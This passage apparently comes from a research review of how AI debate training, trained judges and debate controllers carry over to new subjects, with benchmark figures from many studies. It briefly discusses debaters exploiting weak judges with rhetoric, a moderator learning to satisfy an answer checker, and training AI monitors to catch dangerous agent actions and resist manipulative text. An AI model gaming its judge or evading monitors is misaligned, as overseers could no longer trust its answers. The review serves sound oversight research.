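The comparison model was trained on the same problems with DAPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that amounts to the first two steps of debate training. The match isn't perfect, because the second-round answers give the debate-trained model extra updates. But with Qwen3-4B-Base, the debate-trained model scored 55.8 percent on mathematics after a discussion with only 125 training steps, while the DAPO model scored 52.9 percent with 200. The debate-trained model's first answers were a point worse.

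At test time, five copies of the model answer independently, read one another's answers and revise once. A majority vote before the discussion measures the first answers, and the change in the vote afterwards measures what the discussion added. In mathematics, debate training improved both. With Qwen3-8B-Base and pairs of the most common answers, the vote on first answers was right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for DAPO. Discussion raised the debate-trained model's accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and lowered the DAPO model's by 0.6.

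*Learning from Self-Debate* also offers a simple theory of when discussion should help. Let $p_t$ be a copy's belief in the correct answer after round $t$. If its peers are on average as confident in that answer as it is, then counting their votes leaves its expected belief unchanged. Any expected improvement has to come from its own critique of what it has read:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

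$S$ is the weight of the evidence the copy already holds, $C$ is the weight it takes in during the round, and $\delta$ is how much more evidence the critique gives for the correct answer than it would if it matched the copy's current belief. Suppose the belief is 0.6, the critique is worth two units of evidence, and 1.5 of those units favour the correct answer. A critique that matched the current belief would have given the correct answer 1.2 units, so $\delta$ is 0.3. If $S$ is 10 and $C$ is 7, the belief rises to about 0.618. If only 0.9 units favour the correct answer, the belief falls to about 0.582.

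On this account, a habit of criticising other solutions helps in a new subject only if the model's criticisms there are right more often than its existing opinion. A model could therefore learn to criticise algebra solutions and carry the habit into medicine, where it knows too little to use it well.

### Common sense, preferences and medicine

The Maryland researchers tested the mathematics-trained models on four other kinds of question without further training. The questions cover everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), the most plausible continuation of a short scene (HellaSwag), people's preferences between replies from an AI assistant (HH-RLHF), and professional medicine. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers before and after one round of discussion.

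| | DAPO only | Debate training, random pairs | Debate training, most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 82.2 → 82.4 | 83.3 → 85.3 | 82.9 → 83.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.8 → 77.4 | 79.7 → 78.8 | 80.6 → 79.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 43.7 → 40.9 | 46.0 → 46.1 | 49.5 → 48.9 |
| Professional medicine | 81.9 → 82.2 | 83.2 → 84.0 | 81.4 → 83.0 |
| Average | 71.9 → 70.7 | 73.1 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.8 |

After discussion, the model trained on the most common answers scores 3.1 points higher than the DAPO model on average. It was already 1.7 points ahead on first answers. The other 1.4 points come from the discussion, which lowered the DAPO model's score and slightly raised this model's. With random pairs, the lead is 2.9 points, of which 1.2 come from the first answers.

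Most of the improvement in first answers comes from HH-RLHF, the least trustworthy row. The collection consists of pairs of replies. If the test asks only which reply people preferred, guessing would score about 50 percent, and none of the three models does better than that. The rise from 43.7 to 49.5 could then mean that the model gives fewer unreadable answers or has lost a bias towards the wrong reply. Without HH-RLHF, debate training improves first answers by only 0.3 points with the most common answers and 0.8 with random pairs, but the lead after discussion is still 1.4 and 2.0 points.

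Apart from that row, most of what carried over was the ability to take part in a discussion without being misled. That is a real skill, and the HellaSwag results show how easily a model without it does worse. But it is of little use to someone who plans to deploy the model alone, and the first-answer gains of less than a point are reported without error margins.

These results can't be used to calculate what share of the training gain carries over to other subjects, because they include neither an untrained model nor one trained on those subjects. The comparison with DAPO also can't show how much of the model's medical performance is due to training on mathematics by any method. The table doesn't identify which of the three Qwen models produced these results, so the gains are hard to compare with those in mathematics.

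Summarising news articles was a harder test, because it has no single correct answer. The researchers scored each summary with ROUGE, a family of measures of overlap with a reference summary. On the version that counts single words, DAPO scored 35.8 before any discussion, random pairs 35.6 and most common answers 36.0. Discussion lowered every model's score on every version. After two rounds, the single-word scores were 32.8, 33.7 and 32.9, respectively.

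Word overlap is a crude measure, because a good revised summary may use words that the reference lacks. Still, these results give little evidence that practice in resolving disagreements about mathematics helps with writing summaries. *Learning from Self-Debate* concludes that open-ended writing may need debate training closer to the task, and does not claim that the gains will carry over to every domain.

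Changing the form of the discussion did much less damage than changing the subject. The model had trained on pairs of solutions, but it also outperformed the DAPO-trained model in groups of three, five and seven. When a central agent collected the others' answers, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 54.9 percent in mathematics with debate training and 50.2 percent without it. When each copy could read only some of the others, theScores were 58.6 and 53.5 percent. Debate training also helped a mixed group of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B models, which scored 55.4 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for the same mixture trained with DAPO. These are large changes to the setting, but none of the tests included an agent with an incentive to mislead the others.

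### Using the group's own answer as the reward

Two related methods don't use an answer key. In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025), several agents discuss a question, criticising and refining one another's reasoning. The method treats the answer they settle on as correct and uses the record of the debate to train a single model, which can then produce the next set of debates. The paper reports an average gain of 8.92 percent on GSM-Plus, a collection of altered school mathematics problems, and 5.8 percent on its other benchmarks. Because the 5.8 percent figure is a single average, it doesn't separate gains in distant subjects from gains in other mathematics.

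*Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment* (2025) trains a model to prefer debate reasoning that supports the majority's final answer over reasoning that does not. It reports gains of 16.3 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.6 percent on CommonSenseQA, neither of which it used for training.

A majority can be wrong, of course, and what these methods teach depends on how often it is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, three copies vote independently, and each copy is right with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

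$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

which is 0.648 when $p$ is 0.6 but only 0.352 when $p$ is 0.4. Training on the majority's answer therefore pushes a model further in whichever direction it already leans. It gains on questions where it is usually right and loses on those where it is usually wrong.

A good part of the transfer may come simply from the model learning to give its most common answer more consistently. It will do this in science as well as mathematics, and will score higher wherever that answer tends to be right, even if it has learned no science and nothing about arguing. Real debates involve more than independent votes, though, because a good argument can turn a minority into a majority.

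### A controller that never reads the question

Other researchers have left the debating models unchanged and trained the part of the system that coordinates them. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce what they call blind conformity, in which a model in the minority drops a correct answer to agree with the rest. Their system, DEAR, trains two small networks. One selects which of the other models' answers each model sees, and the other adjusts how random that model's next answer will be. Both are rewarded when the group's final answer matches the answer key.

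After each round, an encoder turns every model's conclusion and reasoning into vectors and measures how similar they are. For models $i$ and $j$, the average of the two similarities gives a score $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. With three models, DEAR then calculates

$$S_i = 3 + \sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{S_i}, \qquad u_i = \frac{3}{S_i}$$

where $b_{ij}$ stands for model $i$'s tendency to consult model $j$ and $u_i$ for its uncertainty. If model 1 has scores of 0.9 with model 2 and 0.6 with model 3, then $S_1$ is 4.5, the two tendencies are 0.20 and 0.13, and the uncertainty is 0.67.

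The selection network's only information about the state of the discussion is three similarity scores, one for each pair of the three models. It does not receive the text of the question or the answers. When two models agree closely and the third dissents, the scores are much the same in algebra as in medicine, so it would be surprising if none of the network's training carried over.

Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the debater. They trained one controller on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and another on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), then tested each on the other's subject. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, and GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with awkward numbers. The last column gives the retained share.

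| Test | Debate with no controller | Controller from the same field | Controller from the other field | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 72.0 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.0 | 48.0 | 45.0 | 63% |
| GSM-Hard | 54.8 | 68.8 | 64.5 | 69% |
| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 75% |

For TruthfulQA the calculation is (76.0 − 72.0) / (83.5 − 72.0), or about 35%. The controller trained on science questions kept more of the gain in mathematics than the mathematics controller kept on the science and general questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to similarity scores being distributed differently in the two fields, which gives the controller inputs unlike those it trained on.

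These figures probably overstate the retained share. The controller "from the same field" was trained on ARC-Challenge or GSM8K, not on TruthfulQA or MATH-500. Training it on the same source as the test questions would probably have raised its scores further, making the shares smaller.

The test sets are also small. Wu and colleagues drew 400 questions from each benchmark that had enough. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval is about −2 to +10 points for the four-point gain on TruthfulQA and about 5 to 17 points for the 11.2-point gain on MATH-500. A paired comparison would probably narrow both intervals.

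The 63 percent for GPQA Diamond is less reliable and means very little, because the eight-point gain in its denominator could be due to chance even on 150 questions. The main experiments used 150 questions, but the closest possible scores to 45.0 on that many are 44.7 and 45.3. The 45.0 must therefore be an average of several runs or come from a different number of questions, such as the 100 that Wu and colleagues used with some other models.

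The retained share also depends on the baseline. Ordinary debate, the natural baseline, used about twice as many tokens as DEAR on MATH-500 and did worse than a simple vote without discussion on GSM-Hard. A vote among 16 independent answers used about as many tokens as DEAR on MATH-500 (12,500 per question against 12,000) and scored 73.3. With this vote as the baseline, the retained share on MATH-500 falls from 75 to 42 percent. It also falls on GSM-Hard, to 55 percent, and on GPQA Diamond, to 25 percent, but rises to 42 percent on TruthfulQA, where the vote did slightly worse than ordinary debate. A different way of prompting the debaters, with no training, scored 77.8 on TruthfulQA, better than the controller trained on mathematics.

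The gains are real, however. In tests with Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues counted how often a model with the right answer gave it up for a wrong majority view. On TruthfulQA, this happened in 41.7 percent of such cases in ordinary debate and in 18.3 percent with a controller trained on ARC-Challenge. A controller that chose at random whom each model should read would be a useful comparison, because having each model read fewer of the others might by itself prevent much of this conformity. Conformity is hardly a concern in adversarial debate, because the debaters are not supposed to adopt each other's views.

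### A moderator that decides when to stop

Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a model that takes the latest answers from two debaters and either continues the debate for another round or stops it and gives a final answer. Its job is closer to a judge's, although the debaters are not trying to persuade it. It was trained on 500 questions from GSM8K and 500 from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. Training rewarded the moderator for giving a final answer that matched the answer key, for stopping when a debater already had the right answer and continuing when neither did, and for writing its decision in the required format.

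The clearest transfer was to StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps. With Llama-3.1-8B in every role, training the moderator raised accuracy on 500 questions from 68.8 to 72.0 percent. Accuracy also rose in three other set-ups, by 2.8 to 10.6 points. The trained moderator overlooked a debater's correct answer much less often than the untrained one, 9 times instead of 42 in the Llama test. Part of that drop may come from stopping earlier, since a moderator that reads fewer answers has fewer correct ones to overlook.

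Results on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, were mixed. The trained moderator got seven more right than the untrained one in the main Llama test, but three fewer when the moderator was a smaller model and one fewer with three debaters. With only 83 questions, differences this small are mostly noise.

MATH500 has enough questions, but the gain on it probably comes partly from answer formatting. With Qwen-2.5-7B, training the moderator raised accuracy from 13.8 to 29.4 percent, the largest gain on any unseen benchmark. Yet in *Learning from Self-Debate*, a smaller model from the same family averaged about 65 percent on MATH500 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't easily explain such a wide gap. The checker used by Hu and colleagues probably failed to match many correct answers, and the moderator, which earned points for its format, probably learned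 in part to write answers the checker could match.

### Training on formal arguments

If arguing is a general skill, training on argument itself, without any particular subject, should be a good way to teach it. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It uses defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a better counterargument defeats it. For example, if Tweety is a bird, then Tweety can presumably fly, until someone points out that Tweety is a penguin.

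Their problems express such arguments in symbols, with explicit premises, rules, conflicts and priorities, and a program works out which claims survive. In half of the twelve tasks, the model has to analyse a set of arguments, for instance by finding where support for a claim fails. In the other half, it has to change the outcome, for instance by adding a counterargument that overturns an accepted claim. The program supplies the reward, and no opponent or judge takes part.

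Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B for 200 steps. On new problems of the same kind, the rate of complete solutions rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent, and the gain was almost as large at difficulty levels beyond those used in training. Most of the gain came from constructing arguments, where success rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent. Success at analysing arguments rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 percent. Debaters mainly need to construct arguments and judges mainly need to analyse them, so we can't assume that practice at one skill will produce the other.

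Outside the training environment, the gains were far smaller. Scores rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 points on LogicNMR, the benchmarks most similar in form to the training environment. Both state their rules and exceptions explicitly in ordinary language. Scores on both started above 92 percent, which left little room for improvement, but the gain on the deepest BoardgameQA problems was 4.4 points. On δ-NLI, a related benchmark, the score rose by 2.0 points, partly because the trained model produced a readable answer more often.

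Scores on other benchmarks did not change. One of these, Belief-R, tests whether a model withdraws an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it. The model almost never did so before or after debate training, even though the training gave it practice with conclusions that new arguments defeat. This is the most discouraging result in the study for anyone who hopes that debate training makes models responsive to good objections.

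On LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, the overall score stayed the same, but accuracy on the 440 yes-or-no questions about defeasible reasoning fell by 2.0 points. The largest losses were 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and 6.3 points on reasoning about priorities. These two subsets are even smaller, and with this many subsets, some scores would fall by chance. But the training was specifically about exceptions and priorities, so one would have expected these scores to rise.

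The largest external gains were on benchmarks that have little to do with argument. Scores rose by 5.4 points on GPQA Diamond, 5.3 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and 2.6 on BBEH, a collection of varied reasoning problems. Training had given no reward to answers that hit the length limit, so the model had an incentive to finish in time. The share of answers cut off by the limit fell from 6.6 to 1.5 percent on GPQA and from 13.5 to 6.6 percent on LiveCodeBench. Among questions where both versions of the model finished, the gains were smaller, at 1.9 points on GPQA and 2.1 on LiveCodeBench, and the interval for the GPQA gain includes zero.

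Kenton and colleagues had raised the same concern about models that learn to reason more briefly, and here this effect explains more than half of the apparent transfer. Deveci and colleagues usefully separate out the unfinished answers, which few studies of transfer do. But they have no comparison model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else, so even the remaining two points might have come from any training with a length limit. They also report only one training run on one model.

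### Self-play on games

*SPIRAL* (2025) trains models by self-play on games that, like adversarial debate, only one side can win. The games are much simpler than a debate, and their rules determine the winner. After training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, Qwen3-4B-Base reportedly improved by 8.6 percent on mathematics benchmarks and 8.4 percent on general reasoning.

This poker training is closer to debate in its incentives than anything else in this section, and the model was tested on subjects very different from poker. The result suggests that a model can learn skills from competition that carry over beyond the game it plays. However, the starting model was a base model with no training in following instructions, so part of its gain may come from learning to reason at length and finish with a clear answer. Poker also rewards bluffing, which can't help a model whose mathematics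 is checked against an answer key but might persuade a debate judge.

### The experiments side by side

The table covers the experiments whose scores appear in detail above. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Source | What was trained | Training task | Test task | Gain | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Self-Debate* | Cooperative debater | Mathematics | Common sense, preferences, medicine | 1.2 to 1.7 in first answers and 2.9 to 3.1 after discussion, over DAPO | Untrained model, and a model trained on the test subjects |
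| *Learning from Self-Debate* | Cooperative debater | Mathematics | News summaries | −0.2 to +0.2 in single-word ROUGE before discussion, over DAPO | Untrained model, and human ratings of the summaries |
| Wu and colleagues | Controller | School mathematics | TruthfulQA, GPQA Diamond | 4.0 and 5.0 over ordinary debate | Controller that chooses at random |
| Wu and colleagues | Controller | School science | GSM-Hard, MATH-500 | 9.7 and 11.2 over ordinary debate | Controller that chooses at random |
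| Hu and colleagues | Moderator | School mathematics and MMLU | StrategyQA, MATH500 (Llama) | 3.2 and 2.0 over an untrained moderator | Moderator trained only on answer format |
| Deveci and colleagues | Single model, no debate | Formal arguments | Thirteen outside benchmarks | −0.8 to +5.4 over the untrained model | Equal training on another task |

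## Trained judges given questions they have not seen

In adversarial debate, unlike in most of the experiments on other subjects, the reward depends on a judge, and the judge has to handle the new subject too. A debater trained on mathematics might reason well about contract law, but the judge might not be able to tell a good legal argument from a bad one.

This matters if the judge will still be needed for the new kind of question. Someone who trains a debater on mathematics and then deploys it alone to answer legal questions no longer needs the judge. But someone who wants to run debate training on legal questions without an answer key needs a judge that is accurate in law, and that judge was probably trained on questions with known answers, as Arnesen and colleagues' judge was on QuALITY.

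A poor judge weakens the proposer's incentive to be right. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the proposer's expected reward by $a - b$, where $a$ is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and $b$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones in mathematics, but 80 and 70 percent in law. Being right then raises the expected reward by 0.6 in mathematics but only 0.1 in law. The proposer is as capable as before, but in law any rhetorical trick that adds more than 0.1 now raises its reward more than getting the answer right does.

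### New questions and new answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar answers separately. The judges see a question with two answers, one right and one wrong according to the answer key, and pick the better one without watching a debate. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

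Each pair of answers appears twice, once in each order, and the judge gets credit only if it is right both times. On this measure, called consistent accuracy, random guessing scores 25 percent and always picking the first answer scores zero.

The questions come from two collections, DeepScaleR (about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, physics and philosophy). To make training data, GPT-4o compared the answers and explained its verdicts, which were then marked right or wrong using the answer key. The judge learns to imitate the right verdicts in supervised fine-tuning, and to prefer right verdicts to wrong ones in direct preference optimisation. A third method combines the two.

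To measure what a new question costs, Singh and colleagues define a question-generalisation score for a judge $J$:

$$\text{QuestionGen}(J) = \text{Acc}_{\text{unseen}}(J) - \text{Acc}_{\text{seen}}(J)$$

A "seen" question is one from the judge's training set, and an "unseen" question was left out of training. Both are paired with newly sampled answers from the same models, so they differ only in whether the judge trained on the question. A negative score means that the judge does worse on unseen questions.

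The table shows the published scores averaged over the judges. Each judge was tested on answers from the same models whose answers it was trained on. Gains are in percentage points over the same judge model before training.

| Collection and method | Gain on seen questions | Gain on unseen questions | QuestionGen | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, supervised | 14.3 | 12.2 | −2.5 | 85% |
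| DeepScaleR, preference | 27.8 | 22.3 | −5.8 | 80% |
| DeepScaleR, combined | 35.6 | 29.6 | −6.3 | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro, supervised | 8.2 | 7.4 | −1.5 | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro, preference | 20.7 | 18.3 | −3.2 | 88% |
| MMLU-Pro, combined | 22.0 | 19.2 | −3.5 | 87% |

Singh and colleagues were surprised that the supervised judges' scores dropped least on unseen questions. This may be because those judges had gained least from training, since the last column shows that all three methods kept roughly the same share of their gains. The combined method is still the best choice for new questions, despite its larger drop. With Mistral-24B, the largest model trained, its score fell from 81.3 percent on seen questions to 71.1 percent on unseen ones, while the supervised judge's fell from 50.1 to 47.7 percent.

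They trained no judge by reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how such a judge would compare. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) cites a comparison in which reinforcement learning preserved more ability in other domains than supervised fine-tuning did, but in models that solve tasks rather than judge answers. The same may be true of judges, but results from preference optimisation on a fixed set of verdicts can't show whether it is, because that is a different procedure from reinforcement learning.

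Mistral-24B improved from 38.0 to 71.1 percent on questions it had never seen, so Singh and colleagues seem too gloomy when they conclude that trained judges struggle to generalise to new questions. The DeepScaleR judges went through their 70,000 training pairs three times, and every verdict they learned from identified a correct solution. When the same problem came back with new solutions, a judge could do well by remembering the answer. Part of the drop on new questions therefore comes from having no answer to remember.

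Some of this improvement may have little to do with mathematics, however. Suppose a judge chooses by the order of the answers in 40 percent of pairs and picks the right answer in 70 percent of the rest. Its consistent accuracy is 42 percent. If training only stops the judge from choosing by order, and it then picks the right answer in 70 percent of those pairs too, its consistent accuracy rises to 70 percent. Losing this habit would be useful in almost any subject, but it wouldn't help a judge find an error in an unfamiliar proof.

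The "unseen" questions also closely resemble the training questions. They come from the same collection and have the same two-answer format, and the same models answered them. The MMLU-Pro judges had trained on the whole mixture of fields, with no field held back for testing. Singh and colleagues trained some judges on DeepScaleR and others on MMLU-Pro, but they don't report how either kind did on the other dataset. A new subject would presumably hurt a judge's performance more than a new question from a familiar subject, but their score doesn't measure how much more.

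### Answers from stronger models

The debater keeps changing during debate training, so the answers a judge sees change too, even when the questions are familiar. Singh and colleagues imitated this by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On DeepScaleR, the change in models lowered accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

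This loss alone is weak evidence about transfer, because trained judges lost 3.6 points on average and untrained judges lost 3.5. The stronger models' answers were probably just harder to judge. A comparison with retrained judges is more informative. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored between 0.3 and 7.6 points higher on those answers than judges trained on weaker models' answers. So a judge that stays fixed while the debaters improve is less accurate than it would be if it were retrained on their new answers.

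Keeping a trained judge up to date may not be easy. Singh and colleagues took judges that had been preference-trained only on weaker models' answers and trained them for one more pass on stronger models' answers. They report that this helps judges adapt, but the accuracies in their main results are unimpressive. On stronger models' answers to unseen questions, the three judges' accuracy changed by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, and all three remained about four points behind judges trained on the stronger answers from the start. Each update also needs an answer key, which would be missing for the questions of interest.

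Kenton and colleagues found that their judge's Matthews correlation with the truth fell during debate training, although the judge and the kind of problem stayed the same. With a weakened judge and a rebuttal turn, a setup that had nearly matched the normal judge's results, the correlation started lower but fell about as fast. They suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more than the level. If so, checking a judge on a new subject once before training isn't enough, because two judges with the same initial score could decline at very different speeds.

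### A GPT-3.5 judge trained on GPT-4o debates

In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller trained a judge on actual debates to see whether this would increase the benefit of debate. Earlier studies had found little benefit when the debaters' only advantage was greater ability and the judge was untrained.

They also used MMLU-Pro, reduced to two options per question: the correct answer and the wrong one that another model found most plausible. Two copies of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, each argued for one option over three turns. The judge was the much weaker GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 500 complete debates with the correct answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned a "blind" judge on the same 500 questions and answers without the debates. This is a good control because the blind judge also learns the answer format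 and any clues in the questions.

On 1,000 test questions, the blind GPT-3.5 judge, which saw no debate, was right 69.2 percent of the time. The trained judge was right 73.2 percent of the time with GPT-4o debates, and 75.2 percent with debates built from the best of four sampled arguments at each turn. When GPT-3.5 debated itself, accuracy was 69.8 percent, barely above the blind judge. A trained judge based on GPT-4o mini went from 73.0 percent blind to 79.3 percent with GPT-4o debates and 79.8 percent with the best-of-four debates, where it gained about as much as the GPT-3.5 judge.

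The trained judge's accuracy also rose with the debaters' skill, measured by Elo ratings. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge ranked the debaters in much the same order, but none of them raised its accuracy above the blind judge's. It could apparently tell who argued better, but not how much weight to give the arguments. Fine-tuning may have taught the trained judge how much weight to give them, since each training debate came with the right answer, but this is a guess. The comparison is also a little unfair to the untrained judge, because the blind judge had trained on 500 questions. The untrained judge had trained on none, so it could have gained something from the debates and still been less accurate.

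Debate did not help an untrained judge on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the set was too small to train a judge on. George and colleagues don't report giving the GPQA debates to the judge they had trained on MMLU-Pro, which would have tested whether that training carried over to harder questions.

The other failure is more worrying for anyone who wants a judge that generalises widely. A judge trained on debaters ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o no longer benefited from the debates, presumably because it had learned to ignore them. Varied training data is the usual remedy for narrow generalisation, but here it seems to have taught the judge that arguments are unreliable.

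### The domain-shift objection

A commenter on the post offered another explanation for the link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it should do best on those. Debates by GPT-4o mini look less like its training data, and debates by GPT-3.5 less still, so accuracy would fall as the debaters got weaker even if skill made no difference. The commenter admitted that this doesn't easily explain why the Elo ratings came out in the expected order.

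George replied in the comments that the ratings stay roughly the same with an untrained judge, which has no familiar debater to favour. To address the objection, he suggested training a separate judge on each debater's own debates and plotting each judge's accuracy against ratings from an untrained judge. He expected the graph to look roughly the same.

The first point shows that the skill differences are real, but the objection was about accuracy. The proposed experiment would answer that objection, and the published results may already answer part of it. The GPT-3.5 judge that scored 69.8 percent on GPT-3.5's debates seems to have been trained on debates by GPT-3.5, though the description is ambiguous. If so, it beat the blind judge by about half a point when judging those weak debaters, while a judge trained on GPT-4o's debates gained four points from the stronger ones. Familiarity with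 the debater then can't explain the difference. But this compares only two debaters, and it doesn't show how well a judge trained on one debater can judge another. A judge in self-play always has to do this, because each version of the debater replaces the last.

### Weak supervisors trained on debates

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang and colleagues used a kind of trained judge to label training data for another model. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debate whether a proposed answer is correct. A 7-billion-parameter supervisor model reads the transcripts and learns from the answer key to classify the answers. It then labels further examples, and the larger model trains on those labels. The method is meant to make the larger model better than its supervisor.

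The experiment used four datasets: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about short texts) and HH-RLHF (preference data). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the key | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Large model, labels made without debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
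| Large model, labels from one supervisor with debates | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Large model, labels from four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Large model trained on the key | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The method works best with four supervisors, each reading a different set of debates, whose predictions are averaged. With a single supervisor, debates add at most 0.2 points to the student's gain. Lang and colleagues don't report results for four supervisors trained without debates, so averaging alone might account for some of the improvement. On HH-RLHF, the reported 70 percent recovery of the gap is meaningless because every score is within about a point of guessing.

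Lang and colleagues split each of the four collections in half, trained a supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. No supervisor labelled questions from another collection, so the results repeat the same-distribution test four times. They don't show whether a supervisor that has learned to read debates about science could also read debates about everyday events. Lang and colleagues could have checked this with little extra work, since they had already trained supervisors on all four collections.

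### Judging as a general ability

In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat judging as part of a model's general ability rather than a specialist skill. If they are right, a trained judge might need little adjustment for a new subject.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B in two stages. The model first imitated 20,000 verdicts in which GPT-4o had explained its reasoning and agreed with the known preference whichever order the answers appeared in. It then did preference training on 20,000 pairs of its own verdicts, taken from cases that GPT-4o had got wrong or judged inconsistently. On RewardBench, a standard test of judges, the trained model scored 92.7 percent, against 87.0 for the publicly released chat version of Qwen2.5-32B. After the first stage alone it scored 87.7, so preference training again produced most of the gain.

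The gain over the released chat model was uneven. Accuracy rose by 11.3 points on reasoning, 7.2 on difficult chat and 4.2 on safety, but did not change on ordinary chat, where both models scored 96.6. The training data included mathematics, chat preferences and safety examples, so the test covered the kinds of material the judge had practised on. Yu and colleagues checked that no individual items overlapped, but they did not hold back any whole subject from training. They acknowledge that the judge is not consistently precise across all domains and give open-ended questions as an example.

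Their main evidence for a general ability concerns whether learning to judge improves answering, rather than the reverse. After judge training, the model averaged 83.4 on seven general benchmarks, against 83.1 for the released chat model. They conclude that judge training improves general ability. But they started from the base model, whose scores they leave out of the comparison, and about a fifth of the training data was ordinary conversation with no judging. The result therefore shows that a model can become a good judge and remain a competent assistant. The largest gain over the chat model, three points, was on a Chinese test of general knowledge, perhaps partly because they asked for about 60 percent of the judging instructions to be in Chinese.

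They also used the judge to label data for training another model, whose score on a Chinese chat benchmark rose from 7.20 to 7.60 out of ten, compared with 7.40 when GPT-4o supplied the labels. Labelling training data is closer to a judge's role in debate training, although the answers this judge compared did not come from models trained to persuade it.

### Tests that change the domain

Few studies have tested a trained judge on a subject outside its training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers only code and logic, and calls it a hypothesis that its findings extend to subjects where answers are harder to check. The best data come from classifiers, which make a yes-or-no decision about a text without any debate.

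In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model to decide whether a user was asking for help with a cyberattack. They then had it judge from transcripts of an AI agent's work whether the agent had done something dangerous. Without training on such transcripts, its improvement on this task was 75 percent as large as that of a model trained on them directly. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the direct training used transcripts from different settings than the test. Training on tasks less similar to the test carried over less.

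Training the classifier on requests that contained text designed to mislead it also made it more robust to similar text in the agents' transcripts, though this depended somewhat on the training settings. Resistance to manipulation, which a debate judge badly needs, can therefore carry over to a different subject, at least when the manipulation is similar.

Martin and Roger also found that the trained model could ignore a change of question. When they gave it familiar conversations but asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the harmful ones, though it had answered correctly before training. General instruction-following training after the classifier training largely fixed this, with little loss of accuracy. A debate judge could fail in the same way. After thousands of mathematics debates in which the winner had the right final answer, it might look for a neat final answer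 in a dispute about ethics, whatever its instructions were.

A more flexible model can also fit its training domains too closely. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests detectors that use a judge model's internal activations to predict when bias will make its verdict wrong. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The most elaborate detector scored 0.902 on new questions from the six benchmarks it had trained on, but 0.751 on three benchmarks it had not. A simpler linear detector fell only from 0.869 to 0.821, which made it the better of the two on the unfamiliar benchmarks. These are detectors of bias rather than judges, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose a debate judge by its accuracy in whichever subject has an answer key.

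## Whether debate without training helps equally on different tasks

Even a well-trained judge needs arguments that contain something it couldn't have worked out alone, so better debating won't improve verdicts on tasks where the arguments add nothing useful. Researchers can look for such tasks without training anything, by having existing models debate several kinds of question and comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the debate. A poor result suggests that debate training might fail on that kind of question, but doesn't prove it, because training changes what debaters write.

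### Debaters with a text and debaters without one

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the first broad comparison. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. In three tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge can't see. These are QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about short passages) and a version of GPQA with an article that explains the answer. Five tasks have no article, so the judge sees everything the debaters see. These cover college subjects, popular misconceptions, formal logic, school mathematics and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth task consists of college-level questions about images.

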